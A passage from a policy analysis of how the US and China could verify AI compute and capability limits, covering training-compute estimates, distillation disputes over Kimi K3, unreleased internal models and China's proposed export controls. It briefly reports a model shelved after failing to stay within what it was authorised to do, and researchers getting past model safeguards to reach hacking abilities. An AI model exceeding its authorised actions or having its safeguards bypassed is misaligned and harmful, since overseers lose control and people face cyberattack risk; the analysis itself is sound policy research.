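| 46.5 trillion | Three times Kimi K2 | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

Huang told reporters that one of Moonshot's methods gets the results of training on 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion. He did not say how many tokens K3 was trained on.

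These figures fall on both sides of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If a treaty set its cap there, nobody could tell from the downloaded weights whether K3 complied. A token count from Moonshot would narrow the range, but it would still be Moonshot's own figure. Outsiders can't infer the token count from K3's size either. The *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) report describes a model with about 3 billion active parameters trained on 17.5 trillion tokens, more tokens than the much larger K2 was trained on.

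Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3, combined their skills in one model, and created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. The nine specialised versions are not part of the download. The formula above doesn't include the compute used to generate a model's practice attempts, which is about two more operations per active parameter for each token. If each sandbox had involved 100,000 tokens of practice, and Moonshot had trained on all of them, this stage would have used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, adding more than 40 percent to the lowest estimate in the table. The true amount could be far smaller or larger.

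Later training can also improve a model without changing its size. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, but K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. An evaluator who applied the formula to K3.1 Pro alone would also need to know that K3's training compute had gone into it.

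### Why capability is a poor guide to compute

An evaluator who infers compute from capability has to assume that developers are about equally efficient. Across nine open-weight models, *JFinBench* found a strong linear correlation (0.82) between size and score. But a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models with about twice its parameters.

Efficiency also changes over time. Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. If so, an evaluator who judged K3 by K2's standards would estimate about 2.5 times as much compute as it actually used. That error is nearly as large as the threefold understatement in the DeepSeek example, so a developer that had broken a cap could plausibly attribute its results to better methods.

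The same problem affects estimates for a whole country. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of US computing power, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, took the remark from a text on the code-sharing site GitHub, so it is second-hand. A founder speaking to investors may also have reasons to stress a chip shortage. Cheung and Wang's figures for AI spending, a different measure from computing power, also suggest a large gap. In 2025 the four largest American technology firms spent at least $350 billion on AI, while the equivalent Chinese firms together spent less than $40 billion, or at most about 11 percent as much.

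If Liang's figure is even roughly right, it is surprising that Chinese models trail American ones by only months on most tests. Chinese companies may be using their chips more efficiently, concentrating them in a few projects, or renting additional chips abroad. They may also be learning from American models.

### When a model learns from a rival's model

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models, as Moonshot did when it combined its nine versions of K3. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model without permission.

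Testing a distilled model gives a lower bound on what a country can deploy, but it is weaker evidence of what the country could have built alone, because the teacher model's developer did part of the work. Compute estimates for the new model leave out the compute used for that work. A country could therefore comply with a compute cap and still gain capability from a foreign model trained with far more compute, so a strong model is weak evidence that its developer broke a cap. The model's origin matters much less when the limit is on capability.

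The amount of copied text need not be large. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that, before K3's release, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models. At an average of 2,000 tokens each, these exchanges would total 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the text in K2's main training run. But later stages of training use much less data. The reasoning stage for the AliceAI model used 280 billion tokens, so a few billion tokens of well-chosen answers could make a noticeable difference there.

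### The dispute over Moonshot

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* also reported Bessent's claim that the authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones.

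Moonshot had already denied a similar charge on 21 July, when Huang said that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and that its improvement came mainly from its original design. China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July in a statement that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. It also argued that distillation was common and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

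Some outside experts questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launched so close together. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, criticised K3's release but accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

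The two sides' claims do not directly contradict each other, since Moonshot could have designed and trained K3 itself and still used Fable's answers in the last weeks of training. The timing is evidence against Fable being the main source, but much weaker evidence against a late contribution. Anthropic's count is more specific than the White House's claim, though it comes from a competitor and predates Fable. Neither government has published enough to show how much American models contributed to K3.

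The weights also do not settle whether K3 was deliberately trained on Claude's output. A researcher who has them can measure how likely K3 is to produce particular passages that Claude wrote, and an unusually high probability would suggest that K3 was trained on them. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that some developers add to a model's text, could also leave traces in a model trained on that text. But the web contains a lot of text written by Claude, and K3 could have absorbed it from there. The best evidence of a deliberate campaign is probably in Anthropic's records of who asked Claude what, and when.

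### What a cooperating developer could add

A developer that wanted to prove its compute figure could keep a record of the training run, roughly as the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 for checking compute limits. The developer saves intermediate copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between each checkpoint and the next. An inspector picks some checkpoints at random, repeats the training from each one to the next, and checks whether the results match. The inspector has to allow small differences, because training on thousands of chips rarely produces exactly the same numbers twice.

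Published weights make a developer's training records easier to check because the final weights are already public. The last checkpoint in the records, once converted to the published number format, must match the public file. The inspector must also confirm that the first checkpoint contains the random numbers the declared method would produce. Otherwise a developer could start its records from a model it had already trained.

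If the developer of DeepSeek-V3 divided its run into 100 equal segments and hid extra training in ten of them, an inspector who reran 20 randomly chosen segments would have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten. This would take about 560,000 chip-hours, or about $1.1 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. A developer could hide all the extra training in one segment, but the model would then improve suspiciously fast between two checkpoints, and the inspector could check that segment first.

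The same records could help settle a distillation dispute, because they would include the training data. But they would also expose the developer's most valuable secrets, and a company that had trained on a rival model's answers would have a strong reason to refuse to share them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that the repeated training take place in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak. They call this "a tall order" and say that most of the methods they review need years of research.

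Reinforcement learning would be harder to check than ordinary training because the developer would have to save the model's practice attempts as well as the data, and the inspector would have to count the compute used to generate those attempts. For K3, that would mean records from up to 51.2 million sandboxes.

A developer could provide complete records for its published model while training a larger one elsewhere. The published weights contain no trace of the other model, so evidence to rule it out has to come from the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres account for all their chips' activity and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

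## How far a country's unreleased models can run ahead of its public ones

The argument's second premise is that a country's best released model is close to its best model. This is easier to test in the United States, because companies, journalists and independent evaluators have published a good deal about American models that the public cannot download or cannot use at all. In 2026 the premise was false for American open-weight models, which trailed the best American closed model by most of a year. Chinese companies release much stronger open-weight models than American companies do, and the gap in China looks smaller, but nobody outside China has shown how small it is.

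### Where the gaps come from

Three gaps can open between a country's published weights and its best model:

- **Training and release.** A developer finishes a model, then tests it and uses it internally for weeks or months before the public gets it. This gap is the internal lead.
- **Closed and open models.** A company may sell its best model as a service and publish the weights of a weaker one, or publish nothing.
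- **Companies and the state.** A government body or an army might train a better model than any company has, or improve a company's model for its own use.

The gaps between open, closed and unreleased models add up, and a rival has to investigate each gap differently. It can measure the gap between open and closed models by paying to use the closed ones. For models still inside a company, the rival depends on what the company, its staff or an invited evaluator discloses. A state project might leave no public evidence.

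### How far American open models understate American AI

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. These are some of the scores in the edition of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Country | Weights | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | Closed | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Kimi K3 | China | Open | July 2026 | 157.3 |
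| Qwen 3.8 Max | China | Open | August 2026 | 156.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | China | Closed | May 2026 | 153.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Open | April 2026 | 151.0 |
| Inkling-Small | US | Open | July 2026 | 150.2 |
| GPT-5 | US | Closed | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | Open | June 2026 | 143.1 |

Inkling-Small, a Thinking Machines model and the best American open-weight model in that edition, scored 12.3 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about ten and a half months of progress. An observer who tested only the open models would have placed American AI roughly where it stood in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

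The premise fails even allowing for the scores' wide margins of error. If Inkling-Small were at the top of its 90 percent range and Fable 5 at the bottom of its own, they would still be 7.5 points apart, a gap of about six months.

In June 2026 the observer would have been further off. The best American open-weight model on the index was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It scored 19.4 points below Fable 5, and the American frontier had passed Nemotron's score by March 2025. In July the country's apparent level rose by 7 points because one start-up released new models, although what American companies could build had hardly changed.

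Thinking Machines was concentrating on models that customers can adapt rather than trying to match the leaders, and was already training more powerful successors, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It previewed Inkling-Small in July and promised the weights after further testing, and they are now available for download (Hugging Face, *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*). In the last phase of training the larger model, Inkling, the company used data from other developers' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Chinese evaluator testing Inkling would therefore be measuring some ability that came from China.

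Anyone who pays for access to the closed models can correct most of this error. Worldwide, open-weight models trailed closed ones by only about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Epoch AI adds that its estimate may be too low, since companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

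### American models the public could not use

Several withheld American models came to light in 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic itself announced. Webster (2026) recounts in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Anthropic used the model to find long-standing security flaws, including some in the OpenBSD operating system. From April, Anthropic gave access only to organisations it trusted, so that they could strengthen their defences.

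Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public the same month. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, while Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. Someone who tested Opus 4.7 would have concluded that Anthropic was progressing at its usual rate, when it already had a model about four months further along.

Outsiders have reason to be wary when a lab says a model is too dangerous to release. The Decoder calls Anthropic's use of that claim for Mythos a publicity tactic that OpenAI had already used with GPT-2. In this case there was independent evidence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported, drawing on AISI's tests, that GPT-5.5 appeared only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so within weeks the public could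 use something close to what Anthropic had withheld.

In October, OpenAI revealed an unreleased model by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts the model had written, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can check the proofs to get a lower bound on the model's ability, but they can't give it problems of their own. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

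In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The most detailed account came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. At Anthropic's invitation, METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR described three unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published, Model 2 had been finished but unreleased for at least three months. METR also found a model from 2022 that Anthropic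 had never released.

Including these internal models raises the estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving. METR found that the company's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's own published figure was 1.7, and METR said its estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The public record of the whole industry shows no such acceleration, since Epoch AI's straight line still fits the frontier and Fable 5 lies within a point of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could treat Mythos as a single jump and the pace as otherwise unchanged, but he argues that the internal models rule this out.

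METR's estimate of the true acceleration is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and signs of rapid progress might appeal to investors. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it free use of their models.

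### What six months of holding back would hide

Epoch AI's index allows a rough calculation of how much a delay can conceal:

hidden points = points gained per year × months held back ÷ 12

At 14 points a year, a developer that keeps its best model back for six months hides about 7 points of progress. That is more than the 5-point gap between GPT-5 (150.0) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0). On CAISI's separate scale, Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly three times GPT-5's odds of solving a given task.

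The calculation matters most when a rival's public models are close to an agreed limit. Suppose two governments agree to cap capability at 165 on this index, and the best Chinese model that outsiders can test is Kimi K3, at 157.3. The table shows what the best internal Chinese model would score for leads of different lengths over Kimi K3. The last column assumes progress at twice the usual pace, roughly what METR found at Anthropic.

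| Internal lead | Best internal model at 14 points a year | Best internal model at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 160.8 | 164.3 |
| 6 months | 164.3 | 171.3 |
| 9 months | 167.8 | 178.3 |

At the usual pace of progress, China would be keeping its promise as long as its laboratories were less than about six and a half months ahead of K3. If progress were twice as fast, that margin would shrink to just over three months, about as long as Anthropic's Model 2 had gone unreleased. K3's score is also uncertain by about two and a half points either way, so even at the usual pace, a six-month lead could already break the promise.

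A treaty would need a better measure than an average over many fields, which could miss a model that is dangerous in only one of them. Whatever the measure, the answer would still depend on how far the country's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones.

### What is known about unreleased Chinese models

Alibaba has changed its policy at least once, when it sold the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only as a service. Webster thinks this was most likely a business decision. Alibaba is a large cloud provider, so it has the machines to serve customers and can sell them other products. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 of a dispute inside the company, in which technical staff wanted to publish weights in full and managers cared more about income from the service.

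Qwen 3.7 Max, released in May, was also closed. It scored 2.6 points above Kimi K2.6, then the best Chinese open-weight model, so an American evaluator who tested only open-weight models would have underrated China by about two months of progress. The two models' margins of error overlap, so the true difference may have been smaller.

In August Alibaba launched Qwen 3.8 Max, its first Max model with public weights, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026). The two highest-scoring Chinese models on the September index, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, were therefore both open-weight.

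However, the September edition of the index includes no model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, but foreign evaluators could fill this gap in the published comparisons by testing them through the Doubao service.

The Chinese company Moonshot has also kept some versions of its models in-house. It reported that one version of Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on its hacking test than the version it planned to publish, and the K3 download did not include the nine specialised models that went into K3. These are variants of models the public has, and none of them is evidence that Moonshot is a generation ahead of its releases.

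No published evidence shows that a Chinese company or state body has a general-purpose model far ahead of the best Chinese public ones, but nobody has published an inspection that would have been likely to find such a model if it existed.

### Why a hidden Chinese lead may be small

A shortage of chips is the first reason to expect a small lead. A secret model takes as much computing power to train as a public one, and Chinese companies have much less of it than American ones. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. According to Webster, Chinese start-ups already struggle to serve their users while training their next models. A secret state project on the same scale would have to take chips from those companies or find its own supply.

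Chinese developers also need publicity. Li Zixuan of Z.ai has said that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after seeing how much fame DeepSeek gained from an open release. He added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API" (the connection through which customers use a closed model).

Competition among Chinese companies pushes them to show new models early. Alibaba offered a preview of Qwen 3.8 Max in mid-July, just after Moonshot launched K3, and said it was second only to Fable 5 before it had published any test results. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests the timing was partly an attempt to disrupt K3's momentum. Moonshot was by then planning to go public within as little as six months, so it had little to gain by looking weaker than it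 was.

Chinese developers mostly describe themselves as behind. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January 2026 that the gap with American models might not have narrowed at all. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* notes that Moonshot acknowledged K3 trailed the leading American models. These statements are weak evidence, because a company hiding a strong model would probably say the same. But companies raising money usually have reason to overstate their models' abilities.

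China's unreleased models would also have to be far ahead of its public ones to surpass America's. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If American companies' unreleased models are three months ahead of their public ones, a Chinese laboratory would need ten months of concealed progress to match them. A Chinese model with a smaller hidden lead could still exceed a capability ceiling, because a ceiling limits what a model can do regardless of who is ahead.

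### Why outsiders cannot be sure

Specialists who study American AI companies and can talk to their staff still misjudged what was happening inside Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration there. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Foreign analysts studying DeepSeek or ByteDance have much less information, although intelligence agencies may know more than they publish.

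The argument from scarce chips also has a weak point. METR estimated that about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration came from using AI in its research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A Chinese laboratory could speed up in the same way without a larger training run. Chip scarcity would still limit the speedup, because the laboratory would need chips to run its AI assistants and their experiments, but an observer could not tell how much it had gained by counting the chips used for training.

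The need for customers doesn't force a company to publish its best model either. ByteDance keeps Doubao closed, and Alibaba kept two of its strongest Qwen models closed before opening the third. He expects Chinese companies to have stronger reasons to protect their weights if they close the gap with American ones or take the lead. If he is right, outsiders would lose their best evidence about Chinese AI just as it reached the frontier. Chinese companies have released open models while China was behind, and that record may be a poor guide to what they would do later.

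A state project could also start from published weights. Cheung and Wang explain that anyone with the weights can run a model offline and train it further on classified data, which matters to government and military users. An army that did this with K3 would not need to match Moonshot's original training run. Its version might be no better than K3 in most fields but much better at hacking. Moonshot's results for the two versions of K3.1 Pro suggest that hacking data alone can make a noticeable difference.

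An unreleased general-purpose Chinese model a year or more ahead of the public ones seems unlikely, because it would take a large share of scarce chips and many people would have to keep quiet about it. A lead of three or four months would be unremarkable, since Anthropic has had one. Outsiders have little basis for ruling out a lead between those lengths, and even less for ruling out a specialised military version of a model that anyone can download.

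### What Washington and Beijing can each see

American officials can examine China's public models far more closely than Chinese officials can examine America's, because they can download the best Chinese models, while the best American ones are available only through services that can refuse customers. Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the general public.

The advantage is reversed for models that are still inside companies. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as its *Progress Report* (2026) describes. No Chinese company took part in the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Beijing can read METR's findings and the American press, but Washington has nothing comparable on Moonshot or Alibaba. It therefore knows very little about China's unreleased models, despite knowing a lot about the released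 ones.

American disclosures still leave out much of what a rival would like to know. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had cut details of what was driving its faster progress because they were commercially sensitive and might help others speed up. A Chinese reader can learn that Model 4 exists and roughly when its training ended, but not how Anthropic built it.

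An agreement on a capability ceiling would not need those details. If a developer let an outside evaluator record its internal models' scores and the date each one finished training, the evaluator could calculate how far they were ahead of the public models. This would expose far less than the training records needed to check a compute cap. The evaluator would still depend on the company to show it every model. Even Anthropic, which had invited METR in, turned down a small number of its requests for data, according to METR.

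## What silence and selective release show when a government controls publication

When a country promises not to build models above some limit and no such model appears, its absence is evidence of restraint only if the model would probably have been released had it been built. Competition among companies makes release likely, but government licensing can make it unlikely. The United States briefly controlled access to two American models in June 2026, and China proposed a licensing system for its most advanced models that October.

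### How much a year of silence is worth

Take again a government that starts at even odds on whether its rival is keeping a promised capability ceiling, and then sees no model above the ceiling for a year. If q is the chance that a forbidden model would have become public in that time, Bayes' rule gives the government's new confidence that the rival is keeping its promise:

confidence after silence = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

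Suppose an observer starts with 0.5 confidence that a rival has no forbidden model, and the rival publishes nothing. If companies would publish a forbidden model 90 percent of the time, the observer's confidence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91. If a licensing office would block 90 percent of forbidden models, it rises only to 0.53.

| Chance that a forbidden model becomes public | Confidence after silence, starting from 50% | Confidence after silence, starting from 80% |
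|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 98% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 10% | 53% | 82% |
| 0% | 50% | 80% |

Five years of silence may be little better evidence of restraint than one, because an office that refuses to release a model on national security grounds this year will probably refuse next year as well. If a forbidden model instead had an independent 10 percent chance of becoming public each year, five years of silence would raise confidence in restraint from 50 to 63 percent.

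Licensing could also increase trust. A government that approves releases learns what its companies have built and can more easily keep a promise about those models, so a rival might start out more confident. But the rival's starting confidence would have to be much higher to make up for the evidence that licensing hides. If the licensing office blocks nine in ten forbidden models, the rival must start at 90 percent confidence to reach 91 percent. If companies were free to publish, it would have reached the same level from even odds.

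### How Beijing came to regulate releases

Silence from Chinese companies was fairly informative until the autumn of 2026, because the state had no routine way to stop a release. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), a July note from Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, pointed out that regulators had no standard procedure for blocking a model before release or for deciding who could use it.

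Chinese scholars had already proposed such procedures. Cheung and Wang describe a roundtable in May, convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, where Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Under his proposal, companies releasing basic or general-purpose open-source technology would only have to notify regulators. Frontier technology would be subject to export controls and a security assessment. Companies would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would publish it only within strict limits. Huang Li wanted a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon.

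On 7 July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reported that the talks covered both open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Two weeks later, Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that the ministry had consulted companies about letting foreign users download weights. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* noted that the measures could go into the next revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. They were added in October.

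Trivium China thought Beijing wanted the kind of influence over releases that Washington was acquiring. It also saw a defensive motive, because if a Chinese company published a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, Americans without access to Mythos could use that model to attack China.

These meetings didn't stop Moonshot and Alibaba from publishing the weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max later that summer. An American analyst could still reasonably assume that a company which normally published its models would publish its next one.

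### What Announcement No. 48 would control

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue. The existing catalogue, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), bans the export of some technologies and requires permission to export those on a much longer restricted list. AI accounts for 23 of the proposed additions, six prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

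The entry that matters most for open-weight models is in the restricted part. It covers the core technology of large models, including the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture and methods for efficient training. A model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
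- It ranks in the global top 10 when the company exports it.

News reports disagreed about how these conditions fit together. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, tied the parameter threshold to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. It did not mention the FLOP threshold. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, listed all three thresholds but did not explain whether meeting one was enough.

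Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), both working from the Chinese text, read the three thresholds as alternatives, so meeting any one is enough. The American law firm Akin reads them the same way in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The annex to the announcement lists models trained on important data under a separate entry, with an exception if such data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training set and the developer meets several other conditions. That exception does not apply to the three thresholds. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would therefore be covered even if none of its training data were sensitive.

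ChinaTalk compared the thresholds with the models available in October:

| Threshold | Chinese models that met it by 20 October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 | Misses strong models that need little training compute |
| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 | A developer can stay just below the line |
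| Global top 10 | Depends on the ranking | Rankings disagree, and the draft names no ranking body |

The parameter threshold would matter more each year. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai already have models above or near a trillion parameters, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

The top-10 condition is the most troublesome for a foreign analyst because it covers the models that show how advanced China has become. It is also broad, because the draft counts rankings for overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and worldwide use. A company could need a licence for a mediocre but popular model.

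### Registration now, automatic licences later

Part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the ministry before sending any of the 40 technologies abroad, and exports already under way must be registered too. The requirement covers sales of a technology to foreigners, licences for its use abroad and changes that put its owner under foreign control, and the ministry can add further cases. It lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this kind of registration in earlier revisions, and thinks the ministry is collecting information to help it decide what to license.

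The ministry's form also includes a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests that this may refer to open-source releases, since a company that posts weights online signs no contract with the people who download them. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

The licensing rules would be looser for open-weight models than the thresholds suggest. In a Q&A issued with the announcement and reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology, with approval "basically" as soon as a company filed. Technology that is already public would need no licence, so weights people can already download would be exempt. Foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on these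 concessions until the final rules appear.

How much the rules would reduce the value of silence as evidence depends on what "automatic" means. If the ministry approves every open release on filing, a forbidden model is about as likely to be published as before, and silence could still raise a rival's confidence from 50 to around 91 percent. If the ministry uses the filing to find and block the strongest models, silence could raise it only to 53 percent. A rival that thought these two possibilities equally likely would put the chance of publication at 50 percent, and silence would raise its confidence to 67 percent.

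Outsiders have little information for choosing between those figures. CSET notes that the existing catalogue doesn't describe how officials review applications for restricted technology. Shivam cites Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who said it was unclear what the fast-track process for open-source models meant in practice.

The ministry promised automatic licences only for restricted technologies, and the draft would ban some exports outright. The banned exports would include AI tools that write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if they pass set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, military or government systems. It is unclear when a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills would count as such a tool. An American official worried about Chinese hacking models should therefore put less weight on their absence than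 on the absence of, say, a Chinese model that excels at mathematics.

### After the comment period

Comments closed on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, defended the controls as routine and repeated the promise to open-source developers. No final catalogue was publicly known by early December. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal.

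Some companies had already become more selective. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had unveiled its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Bloomberg's two reporters linked these decisions to the draft ban, but the companies also had other reasons. Alibaba had sold earlier Qwen models only as a service when that suited its business. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be good enough at hacking, and later at biology, to cause real harm. Whatever the reason, a fall in the hacking scores of published Chinese models in late 2026 would not show that Chinese companies could no longer build better ones.

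The draft rule would not apply to weights that are already public, which ChinaTalk thinks gives companies a reason to publish large models before it becomes final. A burst of Chinese releases in the winter might therefore reflect a legal deadline more than faster research.

### Washington's order on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, four months before the Chinese draft, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an "is-informed letter", which imposes an export requirement on one company without a general regulation.

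According to press accounts, another American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order by exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but he did not address Fable 5. The same day, another American developer announced that the government had asked it to release its new models first to a small group of partners. The department then withdrew the order, according to a headline in the 6 July issue of a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce development centre.

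The order was legally unusual because the department treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had concluded in three published opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software generally was not. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Mythos and Fable had no public weights, so the order shut off the only ordinary way for a Chinese evaluator to test them. China's draft would instead control weights and leave remote use alone, so a foreign evaluator might no longer be able to download a Chinese model but could still test it as a service.

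Taking the models offline hid abilities that Anthropic still had, but the order also signalled that Washington thought the models' hacking abilities were serious. If a licensing office quietly refused an application, a rival would learn neither that the model existed nor that officials were worried about it.

### Flerov and the missing physics papers

A halt in publication can also reveal secret work. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist then serving in the air force, looked through American and British journals in a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and he wanted to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found almost nothing on fission, and the leading researchers had stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded that the Americans had made the work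 secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

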